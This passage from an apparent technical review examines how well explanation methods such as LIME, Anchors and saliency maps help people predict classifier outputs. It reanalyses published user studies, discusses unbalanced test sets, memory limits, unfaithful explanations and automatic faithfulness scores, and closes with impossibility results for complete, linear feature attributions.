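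Later work repeats the pattern. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used 20 beer reviews and 20 news items, chosen so that every model compared classified 80% to 90% of them correctly. Participants first classified the items without explanations. They then saw one method's explanation of each item, which showed how much each concept contributed to each class, and predicted the model's output on that item. Participants could predict the output by adding up the contributions, but a participant who ignored them and classified every text correctly would also match the model on at least 16 items in 20.

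### Guessing the true label

The general rule for two classes is simple. Suppose the classifier is right on a share *a* of the inputs and the participant, who ignores it, judges the true label correctly on a share *h*. If their mistakes are unrelated, the participant matches the classifier when both are right or both are wrong:

share matched = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier was right 81% of the time. A participant who always knows the true label (*h* = 1) and answers with it matches the classifier on 81% of ordinary reviews, and one who knows it 90% of the time matches on 75%. If the reviews are balanced so that the classifier is right on half of them, its accuracy *a* is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.5 for any *h*.

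Unbalanced data always make simulation accuracy overstate what people have learned about the classifier, but they can either shrink or inflate the gain from explanations. When people can judge the label themselves, accuracy without explanations may already be 81%, which leaves only 19 points for explanations to add. When they can't, an explanation that hints at the right label will produce a gain, because the right label is usually also the classifier's output. A person who learns from highlighted words that a hotel review is probably fake has learned something about the review, but she'll do no better on the inputs where the classifier is wrong.

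The classifier's mistakes make up half of the balanced test but only 19% of ordinary reviews, so a gain on the test is not the gain a user would notice. Reporting simulation accuracy separately for inputs the classifier gets right and inputs it gets wrong would solve this. Readers could then weight the two numbers by 0.81 and 0.19, or by whatever shares apply in practice.

### Letting people skip inputs

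Accuracy also rises if participants can say "I don't know" where an explanation doesn't apply. With the toy classifier's anchor, someone who answers only on reviews that contain "not" and "bad" scores 100%.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. They used two tables, one of income records and one of released prisoners whom the model labels as likely or unlikely to be arrested again. Each student had LIME for one table and Anchors for the other. For each table, the student looked at ten of the model's predictions and then predicted its output on ten random test records. The student predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to predict only when very confident. Precision is the share of the students' answers that were correct, and coverage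 is the share of records they answered.

The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of simulation accuracy on all records. If a student who said "I don't know" had been forced to answer and had guessed, half of those guesses would be right. Accuracy is then coverage × precision + (1 − coverage) × 50%:

| Explanations seen | Income: precision | Income: coverage | Income: all records | Re-arrest: precision | Re-arrest: coverage | Re-arrest: all records |
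|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 79.6 | 54 | 83.1 | 63.5 | 71 |
| One LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 66 | 98.1 | 55.4 | 77 |
| One anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 72 | 97.8 | 24.6 | 62 |
| Two LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 81 | 72.9 | 63.1 | 64 |
| Two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 73 | 95.8 | 45.4 | 71 |

Anchors clearly had the highest precision. Across all records, they raised accuracy by 18 or 19 points on the income data, but on the re-arrest data, showing one anchor lowered accuracy by 9 points and showing two left it unchanged. LIME did better than anchors in two of the four comparisons and worse in the other two. The students also predicted a system's answers to questions about two images, with five possible answers. The same reconstruction, assuming one guess in five is right, gives accuracy on the two images of 37% and 35% without explanations, 43% and 42% with anchors, and 47% and 51% with LIME.

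The reconstruction is crude because students may do better than chance on records they would rather skip, and multiplying two averages isn't the same as averaging over students. Ribeiro and colleagues also had a reason to prefer precision, since they wanted explanations that help people recognize when they don't know. Anchors did that, and students also answered faster, needing 13 seconds per prediction with one anchor on the income data and 28.5 with LIME. But precision on the inputs students chose to answer differs from simulation accuracy, so these results don't contradict the small gains that Hase and Bansal found for Anchors when participants answered every item.

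### Remembering the explanations

Some of Hase and Bansal's students understandably had trouble remembering the explained examples. The 16 film reviews explained with LIME had up to five weighted words each, so there were up to 80 words and weights to remember. Baer and colleagues also withheld their heat maps while participants predicted labels.

The examples could stay on screen without leakage, because an explanation of one review doesn't give away the answer for another. A user of a real system could usually look at old cases again. Part of Hase and Bansal's near-zero average gain in the forward test may therefore come from the limits of users' memory.

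The average gain was larger in the counterfactual test, where explanations stayed visible, which seems to support the idea that memory limited the gain in the forward test. But the explained review in the counterfactual test was also nearly identical to the one participants had to predict, so it may have been more relevant as well as easier to remember. To separate the two, an experiment could give half of the participants in a forward test a printed sheet of the 16 examples, with or without explanations. If the gain from explanations appears only with the sheet, memory was the problem.

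A model can also take the place of the human participant. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues train a student model to imitate a teacher model and measure how much more accurately it does so when it receives the teacher's explanations during training. The student gets no explanations at test time, which makes the measure harder to game. It also doesn't forget its examples as a tired human participant might. If explanations help the student model but not people, they contain usable information that people failed to retain or apply.

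Arora and colleagues shortened the time participants had to remember what they had studied by giving them one test item after every two training items, instead of all the training first. Simulation accuracy still did not improve, so forgetting between a long study phase and a long test can't be the only cause of small gains. Whether people can apply a remembered rule or weight to a new input is a separate question.

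### Editing reviews as a finer measure

Participants in a simulation test choose between two answers, and much of what they learn about the classifier may never change their choice. In the toy classifier, a review with neither "not" nor "bad" has a 0.45 probability of being positive, and adding "not" lowers it to 0.30. The classifier labels both reviews negative, so knowing that "not" lowers the probability doesn't improve a participant's score on them. Arora and colleagues argued that a finer-grained measure would separate good explanations from bad ones where simulation accuracy could not.

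Arora and colleagues used 1,600 hotel reviews, half genuine and half fake. People detect the fakes about 60% of the time. A linear classifier was right on 87.8% of the reviews and BERT on 89.8%, so the classifiers use cues that most people don't know. Arora and colleagues also chose the task because participants would have few preconceptions about it.

The 173 participants, all recruited online, were in seven groups of 25, one of which lost two people for breaking the rules. Each did 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. On a training review the participant

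1. guessed whether the classifier labelled the review genuine or fake,
2. saw its output and confidence, with words highlighted according to the group's explanation method,
3. edited the review for up to three minutes to lower the classifier's confidence, while the output, confidence and highlights updated after each edit.

Test reviews worked the same way but without highlights. Participants could not change the experience the review described. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not add an unfriendly member of staff. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each saw the classifier's output on about 225 different texts. They earned 10 cents for a correct guess and 20 cents for flipping an output.

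For BERT, one group saw highlights from LIME and another saw highlights from integrated gradients. Two more groups saw highlights from a "linear student", a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to imitate BERT's outputs for 13,700 further hotel reviews. It matched 88.2% of those outputs. During training, one of the two linear-student groups also saw a list of cue words, made up of the 20 words that the linear student weighted most heavily for each class. Two control groups edited reviews without any explanation.

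| Classifier and explanation | Simulation accuracy | Outputs flipped at test | Confidence lowered at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own coefficients | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, linear-student coefficients | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
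| BERT, coefficients and cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation raised simulation accuracy significantly. The control groups scored about what the matching formula gives for people who ignore the classifier. If such people had a 60% chance of recognising a fake and BERT was right on 89.8% of reviews, they would match BERT on 58%. The BERT control group matched it on 57.1%. From thirty reviews and 225 trial texts, the control groups seem to have learned almost nothing that helped them predict the next output.

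The intervals are again wide enough to include a modest gain. Arora and colleagues estimate LIME's effect on simulation accuracy at 0.0 points, with an interval from −5.5 to +5.4, so the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the true gain was at least about 8 points. The linear student's coefficients may have added 3.4 points, with an interval from −2.0 to +8.8. Simulation accuracy also pools guesses from training and test, including the first guess, which everyone made before seeing any explanation. If explanations only began to help after ten or fifteen reviews, the early guesses would reduce the measured gain.

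The editing task showed differences between the methods that the guessing task could not. With cue words, participants flipped 31.6% of BERT's outputs at test, against 12.4% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between sets of test reviews, the effect is 18.7 percentage points, with an interval from 10.8 to 26.6. It is more than four standard errors from zero, so it remains significant after correction for all 25 effects that Arora and colleagues estimated. Without the cue words, the linear student's coefficients raised the flip rate by 7.3 points, with an interval that just includes zero.

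The evidence for the linear classifier is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In training, when participants could see the coefficients, they flipped 36.7% of outputs, against 8.2% in the control group. At test this advantage was gone (16.0% against 15.0%), and only a slightly larger drop in confidence remained. The paper's text reports this difference as 3.0 points, significant at the 5% level. The table of estimated effects reports 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, significant only at the 10% level. An interval that includes zero corresponds to a p-value above .05, so the table and the text can't both be right. It is safer to treat this effect as uncertain and rely on the cue words.

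### Whether editing measures understanding

The cue-word group flipped the most outputs but had the lowest simulation accuracy of the five BERT groups, 1.4 points below its control. If flipping outputs showed that people understood BERT, we would expect this group to predict BERT's outputs better too.

Editing a review to flip a classifier's output and predicting that output require different knowledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a linear classifier labels a review fake when its word weights add up to more than zero, and that a review adds up to +0.8. A participant who knows only that "husband" has a weight of +1.0 can replace "My husband and I" with "We" and bring the total down to −0.2, which flips the output. To predict the original output, she needs to know that the weights of all the words add up to more than zero, and a list of 40 words is little help with that. A participant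 may therefore be good at editing reviews but poor at predicting the classifier's output.

This supports the editing measure, since knowing what a word does to an output is knowledge about the classifier. The participants also applied this knowledge to new reviews after the highlights had disappeared. At test, cue words made up 18.2% of the words they inserted and 23.7% of the words they deleted, about the same as in training. The control group had the same live feedback and the same three minutes, so trial and error alone doesn't explain the difference.

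But the participants could have done all this with a memorised list of words that push the classifier towards "genuine", without knowing why the words work, how strongly, or in combination with what. Live feedback makes even the list less necessary, because a participant who tries several words sees at once which one works. Arora and colleagues claim only that editing detects single associations between words and outputs. Success at editing overstates how well participants can predict the classifier.

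Two additions to the experiment would show how much of the effect comes from the list. Participants could predict how each edit will change the output before they see the result, which would make the exercise a counterfactual simulation test on inputs they choose. Researchers could also write a program that randomly inserts and deletes cue words under the same rules, averaging 7.5 edits per review. If the program flips about 30% of BERT's outputs, the participants' success did not require understanding BERT.

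## Explanations that misdescribe the classifier

Even a well-designed test will show a small gain if the explanations are unfaithful, meaning that they misdescribe the classifier. A participant who learns an unfaithful explanation perfectly will predict outputs that the classifier doesn't give. Developers of explanation methods routinely use faithfulness to choose between them, so it matters how far unfaithfulness can explain the small gains.

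### How explanations become unfaithful

LIME fits a weighted sum to a classifier that may not behave like one. Its model of the toy classifier was off by as much as 0.40, but it still put all four kinds of review on the right side of the 0.5 threshold. Now change one number in the toy classifier, so that reviews with neither "not" nor "bad" get 0.90 instead of 0.45. With the same copies and weights, the best fit for "This movie is not bad" becomes

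g = 0.30 + 0.30 (if "not" is present) + 0.15 (if "bad" is present)

| Words in the review | Classifier | LIME model | Same output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.90 | 0.75 | yes |
| "not" only | 0.30 | 0.60 | no |
| "bad" only | 0.15 | 0.45 | yes |
| neither | 0.90 | 0.30 | no |

Adding "not" raises the probability when "bad" is present and lowers it when "bad" is absent. A weighted sum gives "not" a single weight, so no choice of weights can describe this classifier. Someone who applied the explanation to all four kinds of review would be right about two of them, and would do worse on real reviews, most of which contain neither word.

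The altered copies cause a separate problem. LIME deletes words, so its data on reviews with neither word comes from fragments such as "This movie is". The classifier never trained on such fragments, and its outputs on them may differ from those on complete reviews. Suppose it gives 0.90 to the fragments but still gives 0.45 to complete reviews with neither word. LIME would produce the same g as above, because it samples only the fragments. Because of the fragments alone, the explanation would then imply that "This movie is not dull" is positive, at 0.60, when the classifier outputs 0.30.

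Saliency maps can also fail in a way that is harder to notice, by depending mostly on the photograph, for example on its edges, instead of on what the network learned. Researchers can check for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which erases what it learned and should completely change the map. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, treats a method as unreliable if its maps barely change. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) notes that Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the gradients at a network's last convolutional layer, has passed this check. But passing only shows that the map depends on the weights, and it could still highlight the wrong things.

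People usually can't detect these errors by looking. *AttributionLab* (2023) explains that if a heat map highlights the object in a photograph, viewers conclude that the network used the object, but the map is wrong if the network used something else. A map that highlights the grass around a dog looks like a mistake, although it would be correct for a network that recognises dogs by the grass.

### A cap on the gain

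Suppose a participant remembers an explanation perfectly, applies it without error and uses no other information. She gives the classifier's output whenever the explanation implies that output, and is wrong otherwise. If the explanation agrees with the classifier on a share f of the test inputs, her simulation accuracy is f, so

highest possible gain = 100 × (f − simulation accuracy without explanations)

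The students in Hase and Bansal's study correctly predicted 62.67% of the classifier's outputs on film reviews before they saw explanations. An explanation that matched the classifier on 70% of reviews (f = 0.70) could have added at most about 7 points, unless the students knew from some other source where it was wrong. Most people will score below f because they forget parts of the explanation or misapply it.

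Researchers can calculate f without recruiting anyone, by using the explanation to predict the classifier's output on each test input and counting how often the two match. They should use the inputs from the test itself, because f can be much lower when a test includes equal numbers of inputs the classifier gets right and wrong. Suppose an explanation agrees with a classifier on 95% of the inputs the classifier gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. If the classifier is right 81% of the time, f is 88% on ordinary inputs and 77.5% on a balanced test.

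Arora and colleagues' editing study allows a rough estimate of how much the cap matters. The linear student matched 88.2% of BERT's outputs. Participants scored 60.5% when shown its coefficients, 55.7% when shown its coefficients and cue words, and 57.1% when shown neither. The cap therefore left room for a gain of 31 points over the group shown neither, and the coefficients-only group gained about 3. That group was 39.5 points short of perfect prediction. Unfaithfulness accounts for 11.8 of those points and other causes for the remaining 27.7. In the cue-word group, other causes account for 32.5 points.

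The 88.2% probably overestimates f on the test reviews. Arora and colleagues measured it on TripAdvisor reviews, and the student had trained on BERT's outputs for those reviews. Participants saw different reviews, half of which were fake. But f would have to be as low as about 60% on the test reviews to explain the scores by itself. That is hard to reconcile with the editing results, in which participants used the student's cue words to flip BERT's outputs on new reviews.

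Participants also saw only part of the student model. The highlights and cue words left out most of the words in a new review, so the best accuracy participants could reach from them was lower than the best the full student could reach. Making the student more faithful wouldn't supply the missing words.

The linear classifier in the same study is a clearer example, because f is 100% for its coefficients, but they didn't significantly raise simulation accuracy.

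This result also bears on how to define faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on language models that explain their own answers, proposes that faithful explanations should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. It notes that LIME's fitting procedure rests on the same principle. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats human simulation as a special case of faithfulness in which the observer has to be a person or an LLM simulator. But if faithfulness depended on how well people predicted the classifier, a linear classifier's exact coefficients would count as unfaithful whenever participants failed to use them. It is safer to calculate f by machine and treat the difference between f and people's accuracy as a separate problem.

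### Heat maps with a known amount of error

With a real classifier, nobody knows the correct explanation, so it's hard to say how unfaithful a heat map is. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating both the data and the AI. Each input was a line graph of 200 time points that combined a random walk (a line that drifts up and down by chance) with one 30-point feature in a random place. The AI labeled the input Class A if the feature was a peak and Class B if it was a valley. The random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the feature was hard to find without help.

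The explanation was a heat map over the graph. The fully correct version highlighted the 30 points of the feature, with some noise added to make it look like the output of a real algorithm. For the other versions, Baer and colleagues slid the highlighted region left or right so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it lay on the feature, keeping the colours and smoothness the same. The map didn't reveal the label, because it showed where to look but not whether there was a peak or a valley.

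The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, were split into four groups of about 50, one for each level of overlap. They predicted the labels of 20 graphs, seeing the AI's label after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without this feedback. The heat maps stayed on screen in both phases, so participants didn't have to remember them. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

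| Overlap with the feature | Simulation accuracy | Standard deviation | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower with 70% overlap than with full overlap (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2). Reducing overlap from 85% to 70% lowered accuracy by 8.1 points. Reducing it from 70% to 55% made no detectable difference, and the data rule out a further drop of 10 points or more.

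The result for the first step, from 100% to 85% overlap, is inconclusive. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower, but the interval runs from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Baer and colleagues had planned the study to detect differences of 8.6 points, but scores in the 100% group varied more than they had assumed. Given the standard deviations in the table, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 10 points between these two groups. If the true drop is 6.6 points, a new study would need about 125 people per group to detect it reliably.

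Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler explanation may be that accuracy at 70% overlap was already close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall. The two drops in accuracy between 100% and 70% overlap were also similar in size, which would fit a steady decline until participants are guessing.

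The averages hide a split between participants who learned the task and those who didn't. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, while many others were near chance. If the other 28 were guessing, the 23 would have averaged about 92%. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Errors in the map therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, instead of making everyone slightly worse.

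Few participants could say what the AI was doing. Baer and colleagues asked them to describe the pattern that separated the classes and checked the answers against the true rule. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heat maps, 12 named peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, such as a trend, and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. Another 23 people, across all four groups, described only the highlighting and not the line beneath it, so they may not have understood what a heat map is for.

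The displaced maps seem to have lowered scores in the 70% and 55% groups by stopping people from discovering the rule. The cap doesn't easily explain those scores, because someone who knew the rule could probably have predicted well even with 55% overlap, when the rest of the peak was visible right next to the highlighted part. When the highlighting covers only half of a peak, the line under it looks like a slope. That slope can go up or down for either class, depending on which way the map has shifted, so the feedback would seem random. If this is right, unfaithful explanations do more damage than the cap implies, because they also make it harder to learn what the explanations have in common.

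The participants didn't seem to notice how much worse the displaced maps were. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 37% at 55% overlap, where accuracy was barely above chance. Ratings correlated with accuracy only for fully correct maps, and those correlations were just 0.28 to 0.43.

Without a group that saw no maps, the experiment can't show whether the poor maps were useless or harmful. If such a group would have scored 50%, fully correct maps added 19 points, more than any method added in Hase and Bansal's study. The gain was smaller if people could have spotted some of the features without maps.

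The percentages also don't carry over directly to real explanations. Overlap with a region is a different measure from f, and real feature attributions may contain scattered errors instead of a clean shift to one side. The simulated AI always followed a simple rule and was always right, whereas a real classifier may combine thousands of weak cues and make mistakes. The experiment does show that unfaithfulness alone can remove most of a gain, and that about half the participants learned little even from completely faithful explanations.

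### Faithfulness scores and human performance

For real classifiers, researchers estimate faithfulness with automatic scores. A common one, Deletion, works in three steps:

1. Rank the pixels of an image by how strongly the heat map highlights them.
2. Turn them black, starting with the most highlighted.
3. Record how fast the classifier's probability for its original output falls.

With a faithful map, the probability should fall quickly. Insertion instead restores pixels to a blurred copy of the image and records how fast the probability rises. Both tests have the same weakness as LIME's fragments, because the altered images, such as a half-black photograph, are unlike anything the classifier trained on. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes retraining the classifier after each removal as a remedy. It also reports the criticism that such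 scores favour explanation methods that use the same kind of blank internally.

There is only weak evidence that heat maps with better scores lead to better predictions, as they should if these scores captured what people need from an explanation. Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 people to judge whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw an explanation. They correlated people's accuracy on each photograph with three scores for its heat map, using heat maps from Grad-CAM and from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the output. With Grad-CAM on everyday objects, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22, so the best score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. In the other three combinations of method and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

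These correlations are weak evidence about faithfulness, because all three scores measure how well a map overlaps with a box people drew around the object. As *AttributionLab* points out, a network may not be using the object at all. Participants also judged whether an output was right instead of predicting it, and they could often make that judgment by looking at the photograph. The accuracy figures for single photographs are noisy. About 160 people answered 30 questions each about everyday objects, spread over 450 photographs and five conditions, so each combination got about two answers. This noise would pull even a strong correlation towards zero.

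The same study also tested a heat map unrelated to the classifier. A separate network produced it by marking the most eye-catching object in each photograph. On everyday objects, people scored 72.1% with this map, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with extremal perturbation and 72.4% with no map. The differences between the three kinds of map were not significant. When people can recognise the object themselves, a faithful map seems to help barely more than one that ignores the classifier.

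Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, used a task closer to simulation and scores that do measure faithfulness. For each of 12 classes, 166 graduates in computing and related fields saw three photographs with heat maps, estimated how often the classifier was right on that class, and then said which of six more photographs it would label correctly. Each person saw maps from only one method, either Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation, whose maps mostly show edges.

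Guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automatic metrics, including two of the three for faithfulness, but Grad-CAM helped people most. Participants with Grad-CAM misjudged 37% of the six-photograph answers, compared with 39% for guided backpropagation and 40% for LIME. Only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was significant, and all three groups did only a little better than chance.

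Kares and colleagues then tested whether people estimated the classifier's accuracy better on classes whose maps had better scores. Across three faithfulness scores and three methods, four of the nine associations were significant. Better Deletion scores went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME. But better Insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME, and better Monotonicity scores went with worse estimates for guided backpropagation. Monotonicity compares the map's values with the rise in probability as pixels are added back.

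These mixed results may owe more to the 12 classes than to faithfulness. Each class had one average score per method, so each association rests on 12 different values, however many people took part. Classes can also differ in other ways, such as how familiar they are or how accurate the classifier is on them. The statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it probably treated quirks of single classes as reliable effects, which could produce significant results in both directions.

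The methods also displayed their explanations differently, so Grad-CAM may have helped most because it was easiest to read. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME showed the photograph only faintly and guided backpropagation had no photograph behind it, although the original always appeared above the map.

Colin and colleagues did have participants predict a classifier's output, and there too, Deletion scores failed to show which methods were useful. Baer and colleagues give two general reasons for such results. Methods that differ in faithfulness also differ in how cluttered or detailed their maps look, so a less faithful map may help people more because it is clearer. The differences in faithfulness between methods were also often small, and Baer and colleagues' own experiment couldn't determine whether even a drop from 100% to 85% overlap matters to people. These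 studies show that a better automatic score is poor evidence that people will predict the classifier better, but they don't show that faithfulness is unimportant.

### Varying faithfulness alone

To find out whether unfaithfulness caused a small gain, researchers can change how faithful the explanations are and keep everything else about them the same. Baer and colleagues did this with a simulated AI, and a linear text classifier would allow it with a real one, because its coefficients are a known, exact explanation. The experiment would need these groups and steps:

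1. One group studies reviews with words highlighted according to the true coefficients.
2. Other groups study the same reviews after the researchers have swapped the coefficients of some pairs of words. The words in a pair should be about equally common and have weights of similar size but opposite sign, so that the highlighting looks much the same.
3. A control group studies the same reviews and outputs without highlights.
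4. Everyone predicts the classifier's output on the same new reviews, balanced by model correctness.
5. The researchers calculate f for each set of coefficients by classifying the test reviews with it.

Each group would need at least as many predictions as in Baer and colleagues' study, about 1,000, to detect differences of around 10 points.

If simulation accuracy rises with f and the group with the true coefficients clearly beats the control group, which sees no highlights, then unfaithfulness was limiting the gain and a more faithful method should help. If the true coefficients do no better than the control, a more faithful method won't help, and the small gain comes from what the explanations cover or how people use them. If the altered highlights push accuracy below the control group's, participants were following the explanations and the errors in them lowered accuracy.

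## Explanations that do not answer the question asked

Some explanations describe a classifier accurately but leave out what the participant needs to know. LIME, for example, estimates how much removing a word changes the output. In a counterfactual test, the experimenter replaces the word with another, which can have a very different effect.

### Two edited film reviews

Hase and Bansal published two items from their counterfactual test together with the explanations that students saw. On this one the explanations seemed to help:

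- Original, classified as positive: "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two."
- Edited, still positive: "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two."

Of six predictions in the LIME and prototype conditions, three were correct before students saw explanations and five were correct afterwards. LIME's baseline and its positive weights for "funny" and "moment" add up to 1.04. The weight of −0.23 for "sucks" lowers the total to 0.81, above the 0.5 needed for a positive output. The edit keeps both positive words and replaces "sucks" with "bothers", for which LIME has no weight. To flip the output, "bothers" would need a weight below −0.54, more than twice as negative as the weight for "sucks". A student could therefore get the answer from the weights without knowing how the classifier treats "bothers".

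The prototype explanation led to the same answer. It marked "but" and "funny" as the words that made the review similar to its prototype, and both words remain after the edit.

On the other item the explanations didn't help:

- Original, classified as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events."
- Edited, now negative: "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events."

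Only 7 of 13 predictions were correct after students saw explanations, and no method improved on the first round. The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", which the edited review doesn't contain, so the rule doesn't apply to that review.

LIME's explanation gave a baseline of 0.91 and weighted five words, each by less than 0.04 in either direction. Even if all five weights were negative, the total would be above 0.71. The five include the three words that the edit replaced, but deleting those would barely change the total. A student who applied the weights correctly would therefore have predicted a positive output and been wrong.

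Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME failed to identify words that were necessary for the output. But LIME may have been right. The classifier may well give a high probability to every fragment of the original sentence. The output may have flipped because of "devoid", which isn't in the original, so a method that only deletes words can't give it a weight. Running the classifier on all eight combinations of the three replacements could settle this. If "devoid" flips the output by itself, LIME's explanation was faithful but didn't help answer this question.

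The decision boundary explanation did replace words, ending with "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", which the classifier labelled negative. Two of its three replacements are in the same places as in the test item. A student who reasoned by analogy would have been right, but would have had to guess that "teary" works like "sappy". The prototype was a review that praised a first-time director for handling a sentimental screenplay. No word scored high enough for the explanation to list, so students could see only that the network treated the two reviews as similar, but not why.

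These examples don't prove much. The improvement on the first item is two answers, and someone flipping a coin would get at least five of six right 11% of the time. The items also differ in that the output stayed the same in the first and changed in the second, so a student who always repeated the original output would be right about "funny" and wrong about "bittersweet". An explanation of the original output gives reasons for it, which might make students more inclined to repeat it. If so, explanations would raise accuracy on the half of the items whose output doesn't change and lower it on the other half, and the average gain would be small. Hase and Bansal published their data, so it should be possible to calculate the gain for each half.

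### Sufficient and necessary conditions

To improve explanation methods, Hase and Bansal recommend distinguishing sufficient from necessary factors. A condition is sufficient if the output stays the same while the condition holds, whatever else changes. It is necessary if the output changes when the condition fails. Anchors are approximately sufficient conditions, whereas a decision boundary path ends in a set of replacements that change the output.

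Lopardo and Garreau's classifier outputs positive when a review contains "good" or contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, the anchor is "good". That word is sufficient, because the review stays positive as long as it contains "good", but it isn't necessary, because "not" and "bad" would keep the review positive without it. No single word is necessary, so an editor must delete "good" and at least one of the other two to flip the output.

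Suppose a participant has to predict the output after the experimenter deletes "good". The anchor is correct but doesn't contain the answer. A participant who mistakes it for a necessary condition will predict negative and be wrong. The same mistake would have produced the right answer for "bittersweet", so people can get some items right by misreading the explanation.

Whether a word is necessary also depends on what replaces it. In the toy classifier's review "This movie is not bad", replacing "not" with "so" flips the output. Replacing it with "hardly" might not, if the classifier had learned that the two words have similar meanings. A path that shows one replacement is evidence about that replacement and, at best, similar ones.

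The damage is easy to estimate for a rule that applies to some test items and not to others. If participants follow the rule wherever it applies and do as well as before everywhere else, then

gain = share of items the rule covers × (accuracy of the rule on them − accuracy without explanations)

Students in the counterfactual test were right about 63% of the time before they saw explanations. A rule that covered a fifth of the edited inputs and was right on 95% of them would add 0.2 × (95 − 63) = 6.4 points, close to what Anchors appeared to add in that test. The match doesn't show that coverage was a fifth. The 95% comes from copies that the Anchors algorithm sampled, so the rule could be less accurate on edits from another source.

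Coverage matters even more in forward simulation, where participants must apply a local explanation to a different input. Suppose that 2 of 32 test reviews contain an anchor from any of the 16 explained reviews, and that students are right on 70% of reviews without help. If they remembered every anchor perfectly, their expected accuracy on those two reviews would rise to 95%, which would add 2/32 × (95 − 70) = 1.6 points overall. Researchers can count these overlaps in a few minutes without participants. If the count is this low, the test couldn't have shown a large gain.

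### What complete and linear scores leave out

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that the scores from some popular feature attribution methods, those that are both complete and linear, can lack the answer. Their main examples are integrated gradients and SHAP. SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, treating the features as the players and an output as the payoff.

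A method is complete if its scores always account for the whole difference between the output on an input and a reference value:

sum of all scores = output on the input − average output on reference data

For integrated gradients, the reference can be the model's output on a single baseline input. Linearity means that if one model's output is the sum of two others', its scores are the sums of their scores. So when a model adds up a separate function of each column, SHAP and integrated gradients score each column using only that column's function.

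Take two invented classifiers that predict whether a person has a high income and use only the number of hours worked per week. They output "high" when the probability is above 0.5. The reference data are five people, one for each row:

| Hours per week | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

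For the person who works 40 hours, both classifiers output 0.7. Since hours is the only feature, completeness fixes its score at 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2 in both cases. Suppose a participant has to predict the output if the same person worked 50 hours. Classifier A would still output "high" and classifier B would not. At 30 hours, B would output "high" and A would not. The participant has the same correct explanation for both classifiers but needs to give opposite answers.

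The proof generalises this construction. One can reshape a classifier near the input in any way that keeps its output on the input itself. This usually changes the average output, but an opposite change elsewhere in the reference data restores it. By completeness, the score is then the same as before. Linearity extends the argument to many columns, because reshaping the function of one column does not change the scores of the others.

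This is also why the theorem needs two conditions. First, the classifier must come from a family flexible enough to include the reshaped versions. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, some of the reference data must lie outside the region the question is about, because the compensating change has to be made there.

The conclusion applies to anyone who infers the classifier's behaviour from the scores. Suppose a participant uses a fixed method to decide whether the output would stay "high" at 50 hours. The method has one accuracy rate when the true answer is yes and another when it is no, each measured on the classifier where the method does worst. These two rates can't add up to more than 1, which random guessing also achieves. For example, a participant who answers yes whenever the score is positive is always right about classifier A and always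 wrong about classifier B.

This worst-case result shows that complete and linear methods can fail to beat guessing, but it doesn't imply that they always do. A network trained on real data may behave more like A than like B, and a participant who assumes that longer hours mean higher income would then often be right. But that assumption comes from the participant and would have helped even without the scores.

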